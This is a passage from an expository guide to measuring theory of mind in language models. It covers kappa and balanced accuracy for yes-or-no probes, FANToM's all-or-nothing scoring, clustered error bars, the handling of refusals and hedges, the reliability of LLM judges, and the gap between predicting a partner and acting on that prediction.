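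A player can project and still win the game. When only the tailor knows, a surgeon who thinks only of surgery will choose "scalpel" and be right. Only the tailor has to look beyond their own profession, and most of the failures came from tailors. The pair's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the surgeon understood the situation, so an evaluator should report results for the two roles separately.

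The expected words are also questionable. Rocca and colleagues had no human players, so they can't show that people who know nothing about each other would settle on "bicycle". "Stitches" is also a reasonable candidate, since it is the only word that goes with two of the others. A pair that chose it would win the game but would not count as a success in the table.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so its near-perfect results may partly reflect links between words and professions that were unusually natural to it. Most of the other models were small, with between 1 and 31 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how leading models from other companies would do. Each success rate for one model, version and way of asking is based on ten games, and two of the ten scenarios pair a tailor with a surgeon and use almost the same words.

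Playing against a copy has the same problem as using one reader for both Ana and Ben. Two copies may choose the same word because they share a preference for it, without considering each other's knowledge. Rocca and colleagues treat agreement on an unexpected word as accidental, but copies can also agree on the expected word by accident. Pairing different models, as they plan to do, would show how often this happens.

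### When the text leaves the answer open

Ackerman found that capable models judged their teammate's knowledge well but their own poorly. Rocca and colleagues found that models described their own knowledge correctly but misjudged their partner's. These findings seem to conflict partly because Rocca and colleagues' instructions tell each player what they don't know, whereas Ackerman's models had to realise it for themselves.

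Differences in ability probably explain the rest. The small models in the word game often failed to use what the instructions said about their partner, and Ackerman's weak models similarly gained little from a list of who knew what. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the instructions almost without error when at least one player knew the other's profession, and Ackerman's capable models used the list nearly as well.

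Together, the studies suggest that leading models from the first half of 2026 usually know what a partner knows if the text makes it clear. They are much less reliable when they have to notice that something is missing, such as an event that nobody narrated or a priority that nobody stated. Written reasoning corrects much of this weakness in the room game, but no comparable test exists for the negotiations.

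Projection depends on the evidence in a similar way. It almost disappeared when capable models had to say what a teammate had last seen, because the story gave the answer. It made a difference of 15 percentage points when a reader had to infer a negotiator's priorities from offers and arguments. In the travel chat, asking whether the agent knows a destination the customer has named will therefore reveal little about projection. It is better to ask whether the agent knows the highest price the customer will pay after the customer has mentioned only a tight budget, since the customer knows the figure and the chat only hints at it.

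## How are yes-or-no answers scored fairly?

At the end of the travel chat, the agent knows eight of the customer's ten details. If an evaluator asks the customer about each one ("Does the agent know which seat you want?"), the correct answer is "yes" eight times and "no" twice. A customer who hasn't followed the chat can get 80% right by saying "yes" every time.

A second customer is right about seven of the shared facts and one of the private ones. This customer has noticed that the agent doesn't know the highest price, but also scores 80%.

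### Kappa and balanced accuracy

Cohen's kappa separates these two customers by correcting for chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement between the answers and the disclosure record, or plain accuracy. The chance agreement, p<sub>e</sub>, is the agreement expected if the customer gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them to the facts at random.

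The first customer says "yes" to everything, and "yes" is correct for 80% of the facts, so p<sub>e</sub> = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so κ = 0. The second customer says "yes" eight times, seven of them correctly, and "no" twice, so p<sub>e</sub> = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Balanced accuracy is simpler. It is the average of the accuracy on shared facts and the accuracy on private facts.

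| | Always "yes" | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts right | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Private facts right | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.375 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 68.75% |

Kappa depends on the mix of shared and private facts as well as on the model's accuracy. A model that is right about 90% of shared facts and 90% of private ones has a balanced accuracy of 90% in any game, but its kappa is 0.80 when half the facts are shared, 0.72 when 80% are, and 0.43 when 95% are. Kappas therefore aren't comparable between games that end with very different shares of private facts. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem but can depend heavily on a few answers. In the travel game, each private fact counts for 25 points and each shared fact for 6.25, so a lucky guess about the second date raises the score a lot unless the evaluator pools many games.

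Chalamalasetti and colleagues used kappa in private/shared because yes-or-no probes are easy to guess. For example, GPT-3 completed five letters games and gave the questioner the right number every time, but its average kappa on the probes was 0.00.

### When the agent knows everything

Kappa breaks down if the customer has disclosed all ten details by the end. Let y be the share of probes to which the customer answers "yes". Every correct answer is now "yes", so the observed agreement is y. The chance agreement is y × 1 + (1 − y) × 0, which is also y. Therefore

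κ = (y − y) / (1 − y) = 0

for any y below 1. A customer who gets nine of the ten probes right scores zero, and so does one who gets all ten wrong. For a customer who gets all ten right, y is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, so κ is undefined. If the evaluator's software records that as zero, the perfect customer ties with the one who was always wrong. Balanced accuracy is undefined too, because there are no private facts to average over.

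A test in which every correct answer is "yes" can't show whether a model distinguishes shared facts from private ones. Post-game probes are especially prone to this problem in cooperative games, where good players tend to tell each other everything. No scoring formula can fix it, so the evaluator has to change the test.

The program could leave five of the ten details off the agent's booking form, choosing different ones for each game. If the agent asks about the seat in only half the games, the model has to read the chat to know whether the agent has heard about it.

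The evaluator can also ask about extra facts that never come up, such as the reason for the trip. These questions are easy to add, but a model may say "no" simply because a travel agent would have no reason to ask. The extra facts should therefore resemble the ones that players usually disclose.

A third option is to probe at several points, as clembench does, so that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often over the whole game. But a model can still score well by basing its answers only on how long the conversation has lasted. The travel version has five items and six rounds of probes. A model that answers "no" to every probe in the first three rounds and "yes" to every probe in the last three would get 24 of the 30 right, for a κ of 0.6, without tracking any of the items. GPT-3.5's average κ in this version was 0.57.

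Chalamalasetti and colleagues also report accuracy in the middle round, where shared and private items are most evenly mixed. The model that only counts rounds would get three of five probes right in that round, or 60%. GPT-3.5 averaged 73% over nine completed games, which is weak evidence that it tracked some of the items.

Reporting errors on shared and private facts separately helps with any design, because overestimating what the agent knows can make the customer miss a cheaper fare, while underestimating it only leads to repetition.

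### FANToM and all-or-nothing scoring

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, took a stricter approach with their 256 conversations that characters leave and rejoin: a model gets credit only if it answers a whole set of linked questions correctly. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee, and Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. The benchmark then asks about this fact in six ways:

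| Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | The model's own words |
| The same question | A choice of two statements |
| Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? | A list of characters |
| Does David know the correct answer? | Yes or no, for each character |
| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | A list of characters |
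| Does Sally know this? | Yes or no, for each character |

The third and fourth kinds of question test what Kim and colleagues call answerability. For these, the model has to work out the breed before deciding who knows it. The last two kinds test access to information and state the breed in the question. All six depend on who was present when Linda described her dog.

The table gives the 2023 results for excerpts containing only the relevant part of each conversation. The yes-or-no rows show F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error into one number, and the other rows show the percentage of correct answers. Flan-T5 XL is a small model that Kim and colleagues trained on part of the benchmark and tested on conversations about new topics.

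| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with written reasoning | Trained Flan-T5 XL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, choice of two | 73.3 | 80.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| Answerability, list | 37.8 | 51.1 | 78.7 | 90.6 |
| Answerability, yes or no | 85.9 | 88.5 | 86.7 | – |
| Access, list | 36.4 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 90.6 |
| Access, yes or no | 90.3 | 92.1 | 86.2 | – |
| All of these correct | 12.3 | 26.6 | 53.7 | 87.5 |

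GPT-4's score fell further, to 8.2, when it also had to state the belief in its own words. Kim and colleagues call such isolated successes "illusory" theory of mind, because a model that knew who had heard about the dog should answer every question in the set correctly.

However, much of the drop comes from requiring every answer in a set to be right. A set contains about a dozen answers, because the yes-or-no questions cover every character. A model that got each answer right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 28% of sets entirely right (0.9<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.28). GPT-4's total also couldn't exceed 36.4, its score on the harder of the two lists. Better evidence of inconsistency is that GPT-4 did well when asked about one character at a time but usually failed to list the same characters. Its answers to the answerability and access questions about a given character were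 consistent only 67% of the time.

The comparison with people is also slightly unfair to the models. The 11 student volunteers completed 32 sets between them, but they did not answer the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant after the lists. The students therefore had fewer chances to fail a set.

The form of the question affected which mistakes models made. In lists, models more often included characters who didn't know the fact than left out characters who did. They wrongly denied that a character knew the fact more often in yes-or-no answers than in lists. Written reasoning mainly reduced the mistake of including characters who didn't know. An evaluator who used only one form could therefore misjudge whether a model credits people with too much knowledge or too little.

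All-or-nothing scoring stops a model from succeeding by always saying "yes", since someone in each conversation missed the fact. But it discards a lot of information, because one wrong answer fails the whole set. It also magnifies mistakes in the benchmark. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, about 11% of sets with a dozen answers would contain at least one error, and even a perfect model would fail them. In a private-information game, the evaluator should therefore leave doubtful disclosures, such as hints about the price, out of any all-or-nothing score.

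### Models of 2025 and 2026

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o got every question right in 11.1% of FANToM sets when it answered directly, and in 40.7% when it reasoned step by step. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models using step-by-step reasoning, with and without a structured summary. Another model, o3, wrote the summary, which set out what each character observed, did and thought.

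| Model | Sets fully correct | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| o1 | 41.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.4% | 41.5% |
| o3-mini | 5.7% | 17.0% |

The summary improved every score, which suggests that part of the difficulty was working out from the dialogue who had heard what. o3-mini's result is odd because it answered 86% of questions correctly on ToMi, an older test with short stories about moved objects. FANToM's longer conversations and stricter scoring may both have contributed to the difference.

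Results from 2026 are higher but harder to compare because they were scored differently. GPT-5.5's 67.4 in the LessWrong post is an all-or-nothing score, while *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored 324 FANToM questions about belief one at a time. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 88.0% right, Gemini 3 Flash 83.0%, Qwen3.5-27B 81.5% and Gemma 4 68.8%. These figures should be compared with GPT-4's 80.6 on single belief questions in 2023, not with its 26.6 on full sets. GPT-5.4 reached 97.5% with the paper's own method, which reconstructs each character's perspective step by step. The remaining errors included assuming that a latecomer who heard only the end of a discussion had heard all of it.

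*ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) uses a less drastic form of linked scoring. It pairs a fact that a character knows with one the same character missed, and gives credit only if the model is right about both. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the individual questions right but earns no credit.

| Kimi K3, with maximum reasoning | Single questions | Pairs | Pairs expected from independent errors |
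|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | 73.0% | 50.0% | 53% |
| Answerability | 73.5% | 52.0% | 54% |
| Belief | 84.5% | 70.0% | 71% |

The last column is the square of the single-question score. Kimi's pair scores are close to it, so the drop from single questions to pairs is roughly what chance would produce. The small model Kev-4B, by contrast, answered 61% of the belief questions correctly but only 26% of the pairs, well below the expected 37%. It probably tended towards one kind of answer whether or not the character knew the fact.

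### Why one game counts as one test

Each percentage in Zhou and colleagues' FANToM results is a multiple of 1/53, so each seems to come from 53 sets. With that many sets, a score of about 45% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, which is too wide to tell whether DeepSeek-R1 was really better than o1. The margin is even wider if several sets come from the same conversation.

The same problem arises when an evaluator runs 50 travel games and asks ten questions after each. The 500 answers are not independent, because a customer who overlooks the message about class, seat and luggage will be wrong about all three. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that related questions violate the usual standard error's assumption of independence, and recommends a clustered standard error instead. With this method, a game counts as one observation if its answers are always right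 or wrong together, as ten if they are unrelated, and usually as something in between.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey research, the design effect, that shows how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per game and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same game. With ten answers per game and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 500 answers count as about 135 independent ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, the margin of error grows from 3.5 to 6.7 points. Spreading the 500 questions over 100 games, with five in each, would give the equivalent of about 227 independent answers. The loss is largest in long games. The places version of private/shared has 240 probes per game, so even with a ρ of 0.1, the 2,400 answers from ten games would count as about 96.

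It would be natural to calculate kappa for each game and average the results, but a game in which the customer discloses everything has no valid kappa. Leaving out those games would bias the sample towards less talkative customers. A better method is to resample whole games:

1. Draw 50 games at random from the 50 played, allowing the same game to come up more than once.
2. Pool all the answers from those games and calculate kappa or balanced accuracy.
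3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Wang and Zang calculated their intervals in this way, by resampling whole stories and conversations.

None of these methods works well with only a few games. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small below that. The ten games per version in the original private/shared are too few for firm conclusions about any one version. For small tests with related questions, *Position* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that estimates how much performance varies between groups. Asking each question several times doesn't make up for having too few games, and evaluators who do so should average the answers to each question before calculating an interval.

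If two models answer questions about the same frozen transcripts, the evaluator can compare them game by game. This removes variation caused by some chats being harder than others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two models.

### Refusals, "probably" and malformed replies

Some replies are neither "yes" nor "no". A model may refuse on the grounds that it can't know what the agent is thinking, hedge with "probably", or write a paragraph from which a program can't extract an answer. How the evaluator treats these replies can change the score more than a real difference between models would.

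Suppose the customer correctly says "yes" about six of the eight shared facts and refuses to answer about the other two. It is right about one of the two private facts and wrong about the other.

| Treatment of the two refusals | Plain accuracy | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.5% | 0.60 | 75% |
| Count them as wrong | 70% | 0.29 | 62.5% |

Leaving refusals out of the score rewards a model for avoiding hard questions. Counting them as wrong treats a model that declined to answer as if it had lost track of the conversation. The evaluator should report accuracy both ways, along with the share of questions the model answered. Searching for "yes" and treating everything else as "no" is the worst option, because "no" is the correct answer for every private fact, so a model that never gave a usable reply would be marked right on all of them.

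When replies appear malformed, the first thing to check is whether the scoring program is at fault. FANToM's program accepts "knows" and "true" as well as "yes", accepts "doesn't know" and "false" as well as "no", and marks anything else as irrelevant. A program like this must match whole words, because "knows" contains "no". *Omanic* (2026), a test of multi-step reasoning, attributes one drop in scores to final answers buried in long prose, not to worse reasoning.

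If a reply is unusable, the evaluator can repeat the question in a new request and ask for one word. The rule should be the same for every model and should never allow a second attempt after a readable but wrong answer. The evaluator should also report how many replies needed a repeat, because a model that answers only after several reminders has had more help than one that answers the first time.

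How to score a hedged answer depends on the fact. If the customer has written "Lisbon", there is no good reason to say that the agent "probably" knows the destination. The evaluator can count "probably" as "yes", as long as "probably not" counts as "no", and record the hedge separately. "Maybe" should count as correct only for facts that the evaluator marked as doubtful before seeing any answers, such as a price the customer has only hinted at.

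## Can another model grade open answers?

An open question, such as "What does the agent know about your trip?", makes the player recall the facts unprompted. It also lets the player say things that a yes or no can't express. For example, a customer who has bluffed about the price can reply that the agent thinks the limit is €400, which shows that the customer is tracking the agent's false belief.

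The drawback of open questions is that someone has to read the answers. If the evaluator plays 50 travel games and asks one open question after each of ten messages, each model tested produces 500 short answers. Text searches miss paraphrases, and human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge.

### One answer, three marks

Suppose the evaluator asks the customer this question midway through the chat, when the agent knows the departure city, destination, date and means of transport. The customer answers that the agent knows about "a train from Madrid to Lisbon in early May, with a window seat".

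Three of the facts are right. The date is vague, since the customer had told the agent 4 May. The customer wants a window seat but hasn't said so yet, so the last claim reports something the customer never told the agent. The table shows the marks under three reasonable rubrics, along with the marks a customer would get for just listing all ten details.

| Rubric | This answer | All ten details |
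|---|---|---|
| One point for each shared fact named, even vaguely | 100% | 100% |
| F1 score, counting only exact facts | 67% | 57% |
| All or nothing | 0% | 0% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the named facts that the agent really knows, with recall, the share of the agent's facts that the answer names. This answer names five facts, of which three count, so its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4:

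F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The first rubric is the most lenient, but it gives full marks to a customer who assumes the agent knows everything the customer knows. A rubric for open answers therefore has to count both false claims and omissions as errors.

A judge's apparent reliability also depends on how partly right answers are counted. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the same 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. They agreed 83.9% of the time if "incomplete" counted as a match and 68.7% if it did not.

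### Checking facts against a list

LLM judges have done best when they had a list of facts to look for. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 160 workplace scenarios from eight sectors, including healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario has three to five agents with private facts. In one, a manager, an HR officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the HR officer must not reveal that one employee is on protected leave. Agents can write to everyone or send direct messages. Their instructions state which facts they may share, and only the evaluator sees a list of what each agent should and should not learn.

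The benchmark has four metrics, each between 0 and 1:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Disclosure (D) | Whether agents share the right facts through the right channel and keep the others secret |
| Inquiry (I) | Whether agents ask the right colleague for the facts they need |
| Privacy violations (V) | How often agents leak secrets, relative to the number of private facts |
| Efficiency (E) | How early agents receive the facts they need |

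The overall score for a scenario is the geometric mean, (D × I × (1 − V) × E)<sup>1/4</sup>, so an agent team that fails completely on one metric scores zero. GPT-5 had the best average, 62%, when a separate request to the same model first analysed what the other agents knew and wanted. Without that analysis, it scored 53%. Its main weakness was inquiry, at 0.29. In about 80% of the failed inquiries across all six models, agents never asked for the fact. People who played five of the scenarios averaged 84% when scored by the same judge.

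These scores measure agents' actions rather than their statements about what a partner knows. But the judge's task is much like grading open answers, because both require deciding whether a text conveys a particular fact.

The judge, GPT-5.2, receives a table of who owns each fact, the agents' rules for sharing, and the full conversation, with a note of who could see each message. It gives a separate verdict on each item in a checklist, and a program calculates the scores from those verdicts. Under its instructions, mentioning a topic does not count as disclosing a fact, but giving a paraphrase or an approximate number does, so "early May" would count as disclosing the date.

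Two of the researchers checked the judge's verdicts on 30 conversations:

| Metric | Agreement between the two checkers | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Inquiry | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Efficiency | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| Privacy violations | 96.4% | 82.1% |
| Overall | 95.8% | 94.7% |

The judge did worst on privacy because it sometimes treated a mention of a topic as a leak, despite its instructions. YS and colleagues consider this an error on the safe side. That is true when looking for leaks, but in a test of what the partner knows, the judge would wrongly count private facts as shared.

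The overall figures also look a little better than they are. The checkers marked each of the judge's verdicts as correct, incorrect or uncertain, so they had seen its answer before forming their own. Two people who each accept about 94.7% of the verdicts would also agree about 90% of the time by chance (0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90). The checkers' 95.8% agreement therefore corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.58, if the few "uncertain" labels are ignored.

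As a further check, Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded 360 of the conversations, covering twelve combinations of model and prompting method. The two judges' rankings of the combinations had a correlation of 0.92. YS and colleagues describe the rankings as identical, which would require a correlation of 1, but they are close. For single metrics, the rank correlation ranged from 0.77 for inquiry to 0.99 for disclosure. An evaluator could therefore use either judge to rank models on how well they share information, but should be more careful when ranking them on how well they ask questions.

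### Judging what a player believes

Open answers about beliefs are harder to grade because there may be no list of facts to compare them with. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) had models play this game with $10 and up to five rounds. The researchers told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, and they call this instruction the player's belief. In the versions they later graded, players wrote about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, their opponent's, or both before each move.

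Three of the researchers and GPT-4o then rated 162 samples of this reasoning on whether it fitted the player's move and whether it fitted the assigned belief. Agreement among the three people averaged 0.54 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance in a similar way to kappa. It was 0.77 for proposals and 0.75 for responders' decisions, but only 0.26 for proposers' beliefs and 0.38 for responders' beliefs.

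The judge's ratings of moves and beliefs had an average correlation of 0.28 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.52 for proposals but only 0.03 for responders' beliefs.

Yadav and colleagues found that the judge often based its rating on the final decision. For example, a selfless responder accepted an offer and cited only the proposer's wish to be fair. The human raters objected that the responder hadn't mentioned its own selflessness. The judge often rated such reasoning as consistent because accepting was a valid move. The judge's prompt may have encouraged this by showing the decision next to the reasoning and asking about both kinds of consistency at once. Hiding the decision while the judge rates the belief would be an easy way to test this.

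The question was also badly suited to some of the texts. Players who had to write only about their opponent had little reason to describe their own attitude, but the raters still had to decide whether the text reflected it. Human agreement about beliefs was −0.19, which is worse than chance, for responders who wrote only about their opponent, and 0.70 for those who wrote only about themselves. Much of the human disagreement therefore seems to come from grading texts on something the players weren't asked to write about.

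GPT-4o graded reasoning from three models, including itself. Yadav and colleagues found no sign that it favoured its own reasoning, but with 54 samples per model, they could have missed a small preference.

### Grading one player's account against another's

When no record of the correct answer exists, an evaluator can compare what two players say. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints.

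Each player who gave a hint wrote down the reason for it and predicted how the recipient would understand it. The recipient wrote why it thought it got the hint. After the game, an LLM judge gave two marks from 0 to 10. The first-order mark showed how well the recipient's interpretation matched the hinter's reason, and the second-order mark showed how well the hinter's prediction matched the recipient's interpretation.

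All 14 models did better on the first-order questions than on the second-order ones. Converted to a scale of 100, GPT-4.1 scored 84 on first-order questions and 72 on second-order ones, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 62 and 21. Models with higher first-order scores also tended to do better in the game. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for second-order scores.

It is unclear how far to trust these marks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased, but they do not name the model they used or report any human check of it. Vague statements can also get high marks. If one player writes "I want to help them play a useful card" and the other writes "they want to help me play a useful card", the statements match perfectly, even if the players have different cards in mind. All the players in a game were copies of one model, which makes such matches more likely.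 An evaluator could reduce this problem by asking which card the hint was about and checking the answer against the cards on the table.

A scale with eleven levels adds another difficulty, since *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models and people agree most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. Even five levels can be hard to apply consistently. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge exactly matched the combined rating of five experts on 89% and 92% of items for two scores, but on only 66.7% for a score with five levels. The judge was almost never more than one level off on that score, so such a score may still be good enough for averages.

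### When several judges agree

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate, but evaluators are often tempted to treat it as proof because a second judge costs much less than a panel of experts. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how agreement relates to accuracy, using illustrated stories modelled on a theory-of-mind test for children.

In one story, Leo asks his mother for a toy race car, then changes his mind and calls out that he wants the robot. She doesn't hear him. The race cars are sold out, so she buys the robot and tells him the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised to find the robot in the bag because he thought she meant the robots were sold out. Models often answer instead that Leo believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind. A judge has to reject this answer even though it mentions the right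 people and toys and a belief.

Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 grade 2,582 answers from a weaker model. Any two of the judges agreed on about 97% of them. On 685 answers to questions that required the pictures, agreement was 94–95%. Two experts then reviewed answers on which the judges disagreed:

| Judge | Agreement with experts on 89 disputed "why" answers | Agreement with experts on 53 disputed picture answers |
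|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 45% |

These percentages are a poor guide to overall accuracy, because they cover only the hardest few per cent of the answers. But they show that judges which agree 97% of the time can differ greatly in quality on those answers. The experts did not review the answers on which all three judges agreed, so they could not find mistakes that all three made.

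A majority vote among the three judges would have been no more accurate than Gemini alone. When the judges disagree about whether an answer is right, two are on one side and one is on the other, so they give two correct verdicts if the majority is right and one if it is wrong. On the 89 "why" answers where they disagreed, the judges gave 73, 49 and 26 correct verdicts, or 148 in total. That is 59 more than one per answer, so the majority was right on 59 answers (66%), compared with 82% for Gemini. On the picture answers, the vote would have tied with Gemini at 74%. Adding judges also can't remove errors that all of them make, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out.

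### Why do some judges do better than others?

The 94.7% in the workplace scenarios and the 0.28 in the ultimatum game can't be compared directly, because the first is an accuracy and the second is a correlation. Yadav and colleagues publish two slightly different breakdowns of the judge's disagreements with the human majority, which imply that the judge agreed with people on 81% or 86% of all ratings. On responders' beliefs, it agreed 75% of the time despite the correlation of 0.03. A judge can achieve this by calling nearly every answer consistent when people also rate most answers consistent.

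A real gap probably remains, and the format of the task may explain part of it. "Does this message give the date of the layoffs?" is a narrower question than "Does this reasoning reflect selflessness?", and it leaves less room for a general impression. But format doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the ultimatum game the judge rated an entire passage of reasoning in every case and still did far better on proposals than on responders' beliefs. Broad ratings can also hold up well. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini scored conversations on relationships, knowledge and goals, and people considered 93.3% of its reasoning valid. However, they checked the judge's reasoning instead of scoring the conversations themselves, which is an easier test for the judge to pass.

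There is better evidence that access to the right answer matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even small models graded almost as well as people when they had a reference answer, while judges without one did worse. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers. The ultimatum-game judge made the same kind of mistake. It was given the assigned belief and the decision, but no example of adequate reasoning. In all 26 cases where the human raters were split on a responder's belief and the judge disagreed with the majority, the judge was more lenient.

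Even with a reference answer, the CoMMET judges disagreed about explanations. A judge can also reject a correct answer because it is less specific than the reference. For the travel game, the evaluator would need to decide beforehand whether "early May" is acceptable and put that decision in the record.

A judge can't match several people who contradict one another, so its agreement with people should be compared with their agreement among themselves. In the study of scientific laws, the judge agreed with experts on one score about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. In 15 of the ultimatum-game judge's 41 disagreements about responders' beliefs, all three people had given the same rating and the judge gave the opposite one, so human disagreement can't explain those errors.

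The studies also used different judges. GPT-5.2, which graded the workplace scenarios, is much newer than GPT-4o, and the CoMMET results show how much the choice of judge can matter. Because the tasks, judges and human checks all differed, comparing these studies can only suggest what makes a judge reliable. A direct test would use one judge and one set of answers, and vary whether the judge has the disclosure record and whether it rates each fact or the whole answer.

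### A procedure for grading

Until someone runs that test, the safest approach is to make the judge's task as close as possible to checking facts against a list:

1. **Write the checklist before reading any answers.** It should contain every fact from the disclosure record, both shared and private, with acceptable paraphrases. The evaluator also decides how to treat vague answers, and whether a hint counts as disclosure.
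2. **Show the judge only what it needs.** This means the question, the answer and the checklist. The judge should not see whether the player won, what the player did next or which model wrote the answer.
3. **Ask for a label on each fact.** The judge marks whether the answer says that the partner knows the fact, says that the partner doesn't, is vague, or doesn't mention it. It quotes the words that support each label and lists any claims that are not on the checklist. A program then calculates the score.
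4. **Have people label a sample independently.** At least two people should do this without seeing the judge's labels. The sample should include answers on which several judges agree, as well as disputed ones.
5. **Compare the judge with the people separately for shared and private facts.** The evaluator should report a chance-corrected figure next to the plain percentage, along with the agreement between the people. If they often disagree with one another, the question or the checklist needs rewriting before the judge's marks mean much.

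For the customer's answer about the train to Lisbon, the judge would label the two cities, the train and the seat as known to the agent, the date as vague, and the other five details as not mentioned. The program would report that the customer named three of the four shared facts exactly and one vaguely, and wrongly described one of the six private facts as known to the agent. The evaluator could then ask in a separate request whether the agent knows the exact day of travel. A "yes" would suggest that "early May" was just shorthand for the exact date.

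## Does a correct answer mean the model uses what it knows?

Suppose the fare for 4 May is too high, and the customer correctly tells the evaluator that the agent doesn't know the second possible date. The customer's sensible next step is to mention that date to the agent. If the customer never does, the correct answer has made no difference to the booking. The table shows the four combinations.

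| Customer's answer to "Does the agent know your second date?" | Customer then mentions the date | Customer never mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (correct) | Probably uses what it knows | Knows but doesn't use it, or has another reason to keep quiet |
| "Yes" (wrong) | Acts on knowledge it doesn't report, or mentions the date out of habit | Has lost track |

An evaluator who only asks questions can't tell the columns apart, and one who only reads the chat can't tell the rows apart.

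### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, object that most tests only have models answer questions. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. They argue that we can't assume a language model that expects an opponent to play rock will respond with paper, as we would assume of a person.

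They measure the literal kind by comparing the partner's actions a over T rounds with the model's predictions â:

literal loss = D(φ(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub>), φ(â<sub>1</sub>, …, â<sub>T</sub>))

Here φ specifies what the model has to predict, which can be actions or something behind them, such as knowledge or intentions. D measures how far the prediction is from the truth. A probe about what the partner knows is therefore a literal test.

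The functional measure is regret, the reward a player misses by not responding to this particular partner in the best way:

functional regret = Σ<sub>t</sub> (r<sub>t</sub><sup>best</sup> − r<sub>t</sub>)

In the main experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who chooses at random averages 0 points, so its regret is 1 point per round. Riemer and colleagues also asked the models to predict the partner's moves, and calculated the regret of a player who always played the best response to those predictions.

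| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |

The Llama models predicted the partner's moves almost perfectly but played little better than chance. Telling a model the partner's next move didn't fully fix its play. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.238 per round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising its reward, and the simple program did better without any such help.

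The high prediction scores may reflect little theory of mind. After 50 rounds of "rock", predicting another "rock" only requires continuing a pattern in the text, which is what language models learn to do first. Riemer and colleagues attribute part of the poor play to the difficulty of reasoning over a long game history. All the models were open models released by early 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between predicting a partner's move and using that prediction doesn't depend on these numbers.

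### Why ask questions at all?

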